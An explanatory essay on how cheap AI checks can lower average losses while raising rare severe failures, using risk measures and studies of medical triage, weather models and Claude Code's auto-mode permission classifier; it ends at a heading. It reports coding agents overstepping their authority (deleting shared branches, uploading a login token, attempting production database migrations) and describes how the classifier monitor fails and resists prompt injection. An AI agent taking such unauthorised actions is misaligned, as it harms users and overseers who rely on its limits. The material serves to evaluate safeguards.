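# Cheap AI checks that improve average outcomes and raise the risk of rare severe failures

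## How a check can be better on average and worse in the tail

A check is a step at which a person or machine can stop an action, decision or product before it does harm. Most activities that can injure people or lose a great deal of money include checks. A radiologist reads a scan before the clinic tells the patient that all is well, a pharmacist reads a prescription, a programmer reads a colleague's code before it goes live, and an inspector walks a stretch of railway. AI systems now do a growing share of this work at a small fraction of the price, and on some tasks they catch more errors than people do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on how far AI can take over AI research, says that automated tools might oversee work better or more cheaply than people can. It also says that developers can monitor an AI agent continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable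 with a human employee.

A cheaper check could let fewer errors through and still make disasters more likely. Whether it does in a given case is an empirical question, and answering it requires a few terms and some arithmetic.

Two rates describe how well a check works. The miss rate (statisticians call it the false-negative rate) is the share of harmful cases that the check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly stops. A checker who stops everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Any checker can lower one rate while raising the other by requiring more or less evidence before raising an alarm. For this reason, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people search pictures for rare targets, distinguishes sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity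 is how well the searcher can tell a target from its surroundings, and the criterion is how much evidence the searcher wants before calling something a target. Better sensitivity can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas changing the criterion only trades one for the other.

Both rates count cases regardless of how much harm each one does. A miss that costs a few hundred pounds and a miss that kills forty people each add one to the count, so comparing two checks also requires severity, the size of the harm when a case gets through. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has an AI judge grade each error an agent makes from 0 to 10, then sorts the grades into low, medium and high. The grades are sensible for sorting errors but a poor basis for an average, because a catastrophe can be many thousands of times worse than a nuisance and a ten-point scale can't represent that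 difference.

### Averages and tails

The distribution of losses gives every total loss that a year could bring and the probability of each. Most of the probability is usually on years with modest losses. The tail is the part of the distribution where losses are very large and their probabilities are small.

The expected loss is the average over the whole list, with each possible loss weighted by its probability and the cost of checking included. If the loss $\ell_i$ has probability $p_i$, then

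$$E[L] = \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i .$$

An average loss can look harmless however bad the rare failures are for whoever suffers them. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), which deals with AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, shows that if nearly every run causes no loss and a small fraction $\epsilon$ of runs each cause a loss of $C_{\text{tail}}$, the average loss is about $\epsilon \cdot C_{\text{tail}}$, which can be small even when $C_{\text{tail}}$ is enormous.

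Finance has two standard measures for the far end. Value at risk is the loss that a year exceeds only with a stated small probability. At the 95% level that probability is 5%:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{95} = \text{the smallest } \ell \text{ for which } P(L > \ell) \le 0.05 .$$

Expected shortfall (also called conditional value at risk) is the average loss in the worst stated share of outcomes, here the worst 5%. To work it out, put the outcomes in order from the worst, go down the list until 5% of the probability is in hand, and average what is there. If the last outcome on the way down has more probability than there is room for, only the part that fits goes in. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, give a formula that does exactly this. Turned round so that losses are positive, and with $q$ standing for the value at risk, it reads

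$$\mathrm{ES}_{95} = \frac{1}{0.05}\Big( E\big[L \cdot 1_{\{L \ge q\}}\big] - q\,\big(P(L \ge q) - 0.05\big)\Big).$$

The term $E[L \cdot 1_{\{L \ge q\}}]$ adds up all losses of $q$ or more, each multiplied by its probability, and the term after the minus sign removes the contribution of any probability above 5%.

Acerbi and Tasche explain the difference between the two measures by the questions they answer. Value at risk is the minimum loss in the worst cases, expected shortfall the expected loss in those same cases. They find it strange that risk managers so often ask for the minimum, since two portfolios can share a value at risk and differ dramatically in what lies beyond it. Bank regulators have since adopted expected shortfall. (It is the simplest member of a family, the spectral risk measures, which take a weighted average over the distribution and can put still more weight on the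 very worst outcomes. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* uses one of these to score agents.)

### A worked example

A hypothetical organisation makes 1,000 ordinary errors a year, each costing 10,000 if it gets through. It also has a 10% chance each year of making one severe error, which costs 50 million if it gets through. The organisation can pay 5 million a year for human checkers, who miss 30% of ordinary errors and 2% of severe ones, or 0.1 million for an AI that misses 5% of ordinary errors and 20% of severe ones.

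With people checking, 300 ordinary errors go undetected and cost 3.0 million. The yearly chance of a severe miss is 10% × 2%, or 0.2%, which adds 0.1 million to the expected loss. Wages add another 5 million, bringing the total to 8.1 million. With the AI, 50 ordinary errors go undetected and cost 0.5 million. The yearly chance of a severe miss is 10% × 20%, or 2%, which adds 1.0 million. The check costs 0.1 million, so the total expected loss is 1.6 million.

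So the AI cuts the average loss by four fifths and makes the disaster ten times as likely.

The tail measures are easier to work out because each check has only two possible yearly costs. Using people costs 8.0 million in a normal year and 58.0 million in a year when a severe error gets through. Using the AI costs 0.6 million and 50.6 million, respectively.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (millions) | 8.1 | 1.6 |
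| Yearly chance of a severe miss | 0.2% | 2% |
| 95% value at risk (millions) | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| 99% value at risk (millions) | 8.0 | 50.6 |
| 95% expected shortfall (millions) | 10.0 | 20.6 |

Expected shortfall here is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. For people, that 5% is made up of 0.2% with a loss of 58.0 million and 4.8% with a loss of 8.0 million, so the expected shortfall is (0.002 × 58.0 + 0.048 × 8.0) / 0.05 = 10.0 million. For the AI, it is made up of 2% with a loss of 50.6 million and 3% with a loss of 0.6 million, which gives 20.6 million.

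On 95% value at risk, the AI looks far better than people, at 0.6 million against 8.0 million, because its bad year has a probability of 2% and the measure ignores anything rarer than 5%. The AI's figure would still be 0.6 million if the severe error cost 50 billion. At the 99% level, where the cut-off is 1%, the AI's figure rises to 50.6 million while the figure for people stays at 8.0 million, so whoever chooses the level can choose which one looks better. On 95% expected shortfall, people do better, at 10.0 million against 20.6 million.

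A common shortcut would reverse the ranking in that last calculation. It defines expected shortfall as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. Acerbi and Tasche show that this matches the full formula when losses vary smoothly, but here the losses jump between separate values. Every possible year with the AI costs at least the value at risk, 0.6 million, so the shortcut averages all years and gives 1.6 million for the AI and 8.1 million for people. Losses from rare disasters jump like this almost by definition, so calculating their expected shortfall requires the full formula.

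The value at risk of several parts together can also exceed the sum of their separate values at risk, which is why Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call it a risk measure at all. Suppose that three such organisations install the AI and that their severe misses occur independently. Each reports a 95% value at risk of 0.6 million, for a total of 1.8 million. But the chance that at least one of them suffers a severe miss within the year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Because this is more than 5%, the 95% value at risk of the three together is 51.8 million. A regulator who added up the three reports would understate it by 50 million. The expected shortfall of the whole never exceeds the sum of the expected shortfalls of the parts.

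This comparison depends on the assumption that a severe error costs 50 million. If it costs $S$ million instead, the expected loss in millions is $8.0 + 0.002S$ with people and $0.6 + 0.02S$ with the AI, and the two are equal when $S$ is about 411. The 95% expected shortfall is $8.0 + 0.04S$ with people and $0.6 + 0.4S$ with the AI, and these are equal when $S$ is about 21. The AI is therefore better on both measures below about 21 million, people are better on both above about 411 million, and between those values the AI is better on average but worse in the tail. So some disputes that seem to be about attitudes to risk are really about how large the worst loss can be. If nobody can put a ceiling on that loss, the AI's expected loss of 1.6 million is unreliable, because it assumes a severe error costs 50 million.

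The example holds ordinary losses fixed and allows at most one severe error a year. In practice, ordinary losses would vary a little from year to year, by about 0.15 million either way for people if each error slips past independently of the others. If severe errors arrived at random at the same average rate, two or more would fall in the same year about once in 200 years. Allowing for either of these would not change the ranking. The example also assigns no cost to false alarms and treats the miss rates as known, and these simplifications matter more. The results in the tail depend entirely on the 20% and 2% miss rates, and real organisations have very little data on either.

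### Three ways a tail can grow

A formula from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems by the consequences of their failures, helps to sort the possibilities. For a single request, transaction or decision it splits the average loss from failures into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability of harm given the failure, and the average severity given both. Multiply by the exposure $N$, the number of actions or decisions that pass through the check in a given period, and the result is the loss for that period:

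$$E[\text{loss}] = N \times P(F) \times P(H \mid F) \times E[S \mid F, H].$$

The paper describes this as an identity, not a forecasting model or a claim that every harm has a price. It is still useful for bookkeeping.

The tail can grow because misses concentrate on severe cases. Then $P(F)$ falls while $E[S \mid F, H]$ rises, as in the worked example.

Tail risk can grow because many places share the same misses. If one model does the checking in a hundred hospitals, a type of tumour it cannot detect is missed in all hundred at once, whereas a hundred separate radiologists would mostly fail on different days and with different patients. This is a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail together for one shared reason. The average number of misses can be the same in both arrangements, so none of the four factors need change, but with one model the misses happen together. (The mathematics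 is covered later, in the discussion of checkers that make the same mistakes.) *R-BED* therefore recommends that evaluators disclose common-cause failures and heavy tails separately.

The risk of severe failures can also grow through exposure. A check that costs a fiftieth as much encourages people to do more of whatever it guards, such as shipping code or renewing prescriptions. If the miss rate halves and the volume triples, with the same share of harmful cases, the number of failures is ½ × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. Each action is safer, but there are more failures per year. Whether the rate per action or the yearly total should count depends on what the extra activity is worth, and a regulator who sees only the rate will not notice this tradeoff.

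Exposure is easy to measure, but concentration is harder, as a study of medical triage (sorting patients by urgency) illustrates. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the general public in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases, put each to the system in 16 variants, and compared its advice with urgency levels set by three physicians. On the cases with one correct answer, the system misjudged the urgency in 7% of responses to semi-urgent cases, 23% for urgent cases and 52% for emergencies. In the misjudged emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed to go to hospital at once.

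The 64 emergency responses behind this apparent thickened tail came from only four written cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the basic versions of the same four cases through six other models. They found 17% under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the case required, all of it on a single asthma case. The rate rose to 50% when the models replied in their own words instead of picking a letter, but every reply counted in that 50% recommended same-day care, which the four-point scale classes as "24–48 hours". They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so the original result may well hold for that product. But it does not generalize to all AI models,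 and a good part of any such rate comes from the answer format the tester chooses.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, July 2026) reports a broader test with a similar but less dramatic result. Three models each answered 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 at each of three levels of risk. They under-triaged 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3% of all questions, but 8%, 16% and 22% of the high-risk ones, so the high-risk third accounted for a little over half of each model's under-triage. Some of this difference comes from the triage scale, because under-triage is the only possible mistake at the top level of urgency and is impossible at the bottom level. The models did worse on severe cases than on mild ones in both tests, but no nurses or doctors took either test, so the results don't show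 whether people do better on the severe cases.

In weather forecasting, researchers have compared AI models with the older physics-based ones. The AI models rival them while using a fraction of the computing power, but could plausibly do worse on extremes, because they learn from a few decades of past weather and a record-breaking heatwave is by definition outside that range. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes apparently conflicting results. One study found AI models worse at record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and another found them marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. *Beyond the record* (2026) partly resolves this. The earlier worries came from models that issue a single best forecast, whereas this paper tested whether systems that issue a range of possible outcomes gave a meaningful probability to the record-breaking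 one. On most variables and lead times, those systems beat even the leading physics-based ones, including beyond local historical records. At least for that kind of forecast, the expected weakness on extremes mostly did not appear.

### The human baseline

An AI check raises the risk of rare severe failures only relative to a baseline, which is usually people doing the same check. That baseline is how well people perform the check in practice, which can be far worse than how well a careful person could perform it.

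Fortune (2015) reported that government agents posing as passengers got weapons and explosives past screeners at American airports in 67 of 70 undercover tests. A hospital study found a similar but milder problem. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. When six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, they missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than radiologists had missed in their daily work.

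Rarity itself seems to be the cause. According to Caruso and colleagues, making targets rare is enough to raise miss rates in experiments from 10% to 30–40%, and professional searchers show a similar pattern to novices. Rarity mainly changes the searchers' criterion. They can still recognize a target, but after a long run of harmless cases they want more evidence before reporting one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods tried to reduce this effect, including slowing searchers down and having them work in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms.

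The worked example assumes that people miss only 2% of severe errors. That is generous unless those errors are also glaring, because severe errors are rare and people are worst at finding rare targets. Suppose people actually miss 30%, with the AI's performance unchanged. The yearly chance of a severe miss is then 3% with people and 2% with the AI, and the 95% expected shortfall is 38.0 million with people and 20.6 million with the AI. The AI is better on every measure in the table, though only narrowly on 99% value at risk (50.6 million, against 58.0 million with people). The AI has the lower expected shortfall whenever people miss more than 12.6% of severe errors. Between 12.6% and 20%, it still misses more severe errors than people do, but it saves enough on wages and ordinary errors to make up for that within the worst 5% of years.

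Regulators of self-driving cars have had to choose an explicit baseline. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three options from the Law Commissions: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average driver is the lowest standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. As evidence that current vehicles beat the average driver, the consultation cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The government nevertheless proposes the competent and careful driver as its standard. It declined to quantify that standard because British deployments will be too small for some time to show whether a vehicle had met it.

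A standard without a number still needs a way to define what a careful driver would have done, and the definition chosen can determine the result. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping contains two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, replayed 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in, with each model in turn controlling the brakes. One model braked later than the real drivers and crashed three times, while the other generally braked much earlier than they had. The same automated car could therefore look safer than a careful human when compared with the first model and more dangerous when compared with the second. The real drivers avoided a crash in all 38 cases, but the researchers selected only near-crashes, which excluded drivers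 who had failed to brake in time.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI check has let no severe error through in $n$ independent trials. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is then about $3/n$, a result known as the "rule of three". If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of no failures solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that $p$ is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without any complications. For example, a hundred patients without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of 3%.

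By this rule, showing that the AI in the worked example misses no more than 2% of severe errors, as people do, would require it to catch 150 out of 150. The organisation makes one severe error every ten years, so waiting for 150 would take 1,500 years, and the only practical option is to plant them. Everyday experience is almost worthless as evidence, because an organisation with a 2% yearly chance of a severe miss has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and its managers will naturally conclude that the AI works.

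Bounding a failure rate this way also requires the trials to be independent. In a supplementary test, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health textbook emergencies and found no under-triage in 128 responses. If those were 128 independent trials, the failure rate would be at most 2.3%. But the responses were to variations on four conditions (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), so as a test of how the system handles new kinds of emergency, they are closer to four trials. Four successes in four trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The same system failed in about half of its responses to the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

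The upper bound is also easy to misuse as a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest about $2/(5n)$ as an estimate when there have been no failures, and warn that the pessimism compounds when several upper bounds go into one calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that deliberately conservative bounds can backfire in later decisions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant suffered, which can make some of them look more common than they are. For an AI that has caught all 50 planted severe errors, the upper bound on its miss rate is 6% and the estimate is 0.8%. Compared with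 a plain average of 2% for people, the AI looks three times as bad if we use the bound and more than twice as good if we use the estimate. A fair comparison needs the same kind of figure for both, so people have to be tested on planted severe errors too.

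## Permission checks on coding agents: Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's Claude Code is a coding agent. A developer describes a task in plain language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until the task is done. Some of those commands can do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives three examples from the company's internal log of cases in which the agent overstepped. The agent deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to run migrations (structural changes) on a live production database.

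Claude Code used to show a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file, and the user clicked to approve or refuse. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team users, so that a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic tested people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands, so there is more data on this change than on most replacements of a human check with an AI one.

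### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts only protect developers who read them, and developers who have to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day tend to stop reading. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts according to the March article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review commands, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they do push back when they have something worth reading. But by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, with many of the rules broad enough to cover almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode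 that skips permission checks. Auto mode therefore replaced a mixture of careful review, reflexive clicking and no review.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic first released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for people who would otherwise have turned off permission prompts. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. It also warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when the classifier had too little information about the environment.

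Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode doesn't check tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, or actions that the user's own rules allow, though it suspends the broadest of those rules. It also doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that the user can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes outside the project folder.

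The classifier is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and withholds the output because it may contain instructions planted by an attacker. But without this information, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a proper search or a guess. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or interfering with shared systems. By default, the classifier treats anything the agent does on its own initiative as unauthorised.

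Each decision has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, "block" or "allow", and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and run at once. If the answer is "block", the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. This slower reasoning, which takes more computation, runs only on the few actions that look suspicious, and the whole check adds so little computation that Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for it. But the second stage sees only the actions that the first stage blocked. It can clear false alarms, but it can't catch harmful actions that the first stage allowed, and it may release some that the first stage blocked.

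When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the user has to approve actions again, or the run ends if no user is available. This is a simple reversion trigger, a measured threshold at which the human check must be restored. The trigger counts only blocked actions, so it would never go off if the classifier let every dangerous action through.

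### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions are real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help.

| Test set | Cases | What the rate measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
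| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions. Without it, auto mode would hardly be usable, because false alarms would use up the allowance of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions. But the second stage also raises the miss rate on overeager actions by about ten percentage points.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the extra misses are. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage then avoids about 810 false alarms and lets through roughly one more dangerous action. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so if a retry takes five seconds, the second stage saves a little over an hour. That easily outweighs the loss of a branch that somebody can restore in ten minutes, but it comes nowhere near making up for the loss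 of a production database.

The 17% is also a shaky number. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

and with $\hat p = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$ (for 95% confidence) it runs from 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is odd in another way, because no whole number of cases out of 52 gives it: three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

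Anthropic took each of the 52 cases from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. We also can't tell from these data whether people or the classifier do better, because the human catch rate on the cases that an employee refused is 100% by construction.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, it sometimes treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. The harm from this kind of error has no natural upper limit, because the classifier can misread consent to a large action as easily as to a small one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found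 no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

In the August study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, which took place in an environment set up for the study, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%).

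Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those that it caught. If the 1,053 commands count as separate cases, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier. If their errors had been independent, the testers would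 have stopped 13.6% of the missed commands, or about 16, raising the total caught to 90.5%.

Even with independent errors, these testers would have added only 1.5 percentage points, mainly because they caught so little overall. A reviewer who stopped half of the 116 would have raised the total to 94.5%, but the study provides no evidence of how many developers are that good.

The testers got worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits the laboratory finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and suggests that their 13.6% rate would be even lower over a full working day.

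Other features of the design probably made people look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have approved it for that reason. Anthropic attributes most of the classifier's misses on real work to cases where the user had partly consented to the action. The swapped command presumably lacked even partial consent, because it hadn't followed from anything the testers had asked for, so the 89% may overstate how well the classifier performs on real work. Anthropic also doesn't state how many different commands it used. If there were only a handful, the classifier's 116 misses could come from one or two commands that it always allows, and the 1,053 trials would provide much less evidence than their number suggests, as with the four medical conditions in the triage test of ChatGPT Health.

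None of this is likely to eliminate a 75-point gap. Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about AI coding tools, found it entirely believable that the classifier beats people who must constantly click "OK". But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent confirmation.

### Ambiguous instructions

Independent tests have found much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 routine requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared cluster or deleting stale files. Many of the requests were vague about which objects they covered, and the objects the user had authority to change were next to similar ones that belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them exceeded the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of those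 142, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval: 74% to 87%).

Of the 115 misses, 51 were types of action that the design exempts from review. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 69 legitimate ones (32%). An AI model labelled the actions, and a human annotator agreed with it on 44 of a sample of 50. Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they built their requests to probe the boundary of what the user had authorised, while Anthropic collected cases of overreach from ordinary work. Their figure therefore shows how badly the check can do on one recognisable kind of request, not how often auto mode fails in normal use.

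The weakness persists in newer models. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks in November on a more recent version of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), while Codex missed 93% and Qwen Code 80%. Claude Code's classifier also blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions (37%). The difference between that rate and the 46% of out-of-scope actions it blocked could easily be due to chance. With only 24 cases, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 35% to 72%. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions again, the classifier missed 10 on one occasion and 16 on another.

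The researchers attribute the checkers' errors to missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For instance, one user asked the agent to delete old files in a certain range but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's misses on the same actions fell from 16 of 24 to 2 of 24, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the three agents started the tasks afresh with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real instructions seldom are.

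A stronger checking model did not help. With Codex and Qwen Code, misses did not fall. With Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model never returned a verdict in the second stage, and the product treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

The person who typed the request knows whose files they meant, so if they read the permission prompt, they can apply a rule that nobody wrote down. No classifier can do this, however capable. Neither research team had people review the same actions, so it is unknown how often users would notice a colleague's name in a long command on their sixtieth prompt of the day.

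### Whether severe failures became rarer

None of these miss rates takes severity into account. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to do so. It presents a check with actions that the task doesn't need and weights each one the check wrongly allows by harm. The weights range from 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user to 27 for an irreversible one that affects other people or money. The five defences the researchers tested, including auto mode, differed widely in how much unneeded power they left open, and the scores changed when the researchers repeated the same questions.

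Anthropic's best evidence on severe harm comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 stands for damage such as deleting rows from a production database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harmful actions graded 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

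These figures suggest that auto mode did not make severe harms more common, but they don't establish it. Both are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor the proportion of each kind that its monitoring flagged. If the monitoring flagged auto mode sessions at more than 2.6 times the rate of manual sessions (6.3 divided by 2.4), severe harms per session would be higher under auto mode. Users also chose their own mode at the time. Cautious developers may have kept manual approval for work that could go badly wrong, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is. The published figures also omit the rate of grade 10 harms, which would be the real tail.

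In Ji and colleagues' data, misses did not appear to concentrate on severe cases. Half of the requests concerned low-risk targets and half high-risk ones, such as production systems. The classifier missed 88% of overreach on low-risk targets and 75% on high-risk ones, though the intervals overlap. The false alarm rate was 9% for low-risk targets and 35% for high-risk ones. The classifier seems to block on less evidence when the stakes look high, as a check should, but it still missed most of the high-risk overreach.

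The evidence for concentration is therefore weak, and what there is points slightly against it. But every user of auto mode relies on the same classifier, so a single failure can affect all of them. If the agent proposes the same dangerous command to 1,000 users, and each stops it with the testers' probability of 13.6%, about 864 suffer the damage. If the classifier instead catches that command either everywhere or nowhere, and misses 11% of commands, there is an 11% chance that all 1,000 suffer and an 89% chance that nobody does. Compared with users this inattentive, the classifier cuts the average from 864 to 110 and raises the worst case only from about 864 to 1,000. If users would stop 90% of such commands, however, the classifier is slightly worse on average (110 against 100) and ten times worse in the bad case (1,000 against 100).

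The example leaves out how people learn of a problem. Even poor reviewers would stop the command 136 times, and some of them would complain publicly. The classifier would never block a command it doesn't recognise as dangerous, so people would first learn of the problem from the damage.

Because many developers rely on the same classifier, Anthropic can also improve the check for all of them at once, which it could not do if each developer approved actions by hand. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On the combined attack sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Anthropic can also turn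 auto mode off centrally, in which case new sessions start with manual approval, according to *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the product's documentation.

Another commissioned test suggests that Claude models resist prompt injection well, but it provides little evidence about the permission check. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the agent reads, meant to hijack it) ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, zero successes in 72 distinct scenarios is still consistent with a success rate of about 4% on new ones. The company had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. Most importantly, only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any permission check, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Approvals matter more when the underlying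 model resists less. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, ran six coding tools on a different model, GLM-5.2, and found that switching to automatic approval raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%. Their comparison covers modes that skip confirmations in general and does not test Anthropic's classifier.

Agent activity has clearly grown. Among business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for merging. If severe harms per unit of work really fell in the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4, a 25% increase in work would still leave total severe harms at about half their earlier level. Activity would have to grow 2.6-fold to cancel the reduction, which is quite possible. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. It describes an engineer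 at Nuro, a maker of self-driving technology, who runs three or four sessions at once and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) says that a single run can delegate work to as many as a thousand copies of the agent.

Longer runs may also make each failure worse. A developer who has to approve commands every few minutes may notice that the agent has spent half an hour on the wrong server, even without reading the commands properly. If nobody is watching, the damage from a mistake that the classifier allows can grow overnight. Anthropic has published nothing that shows how often this happens.

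### Where people still review

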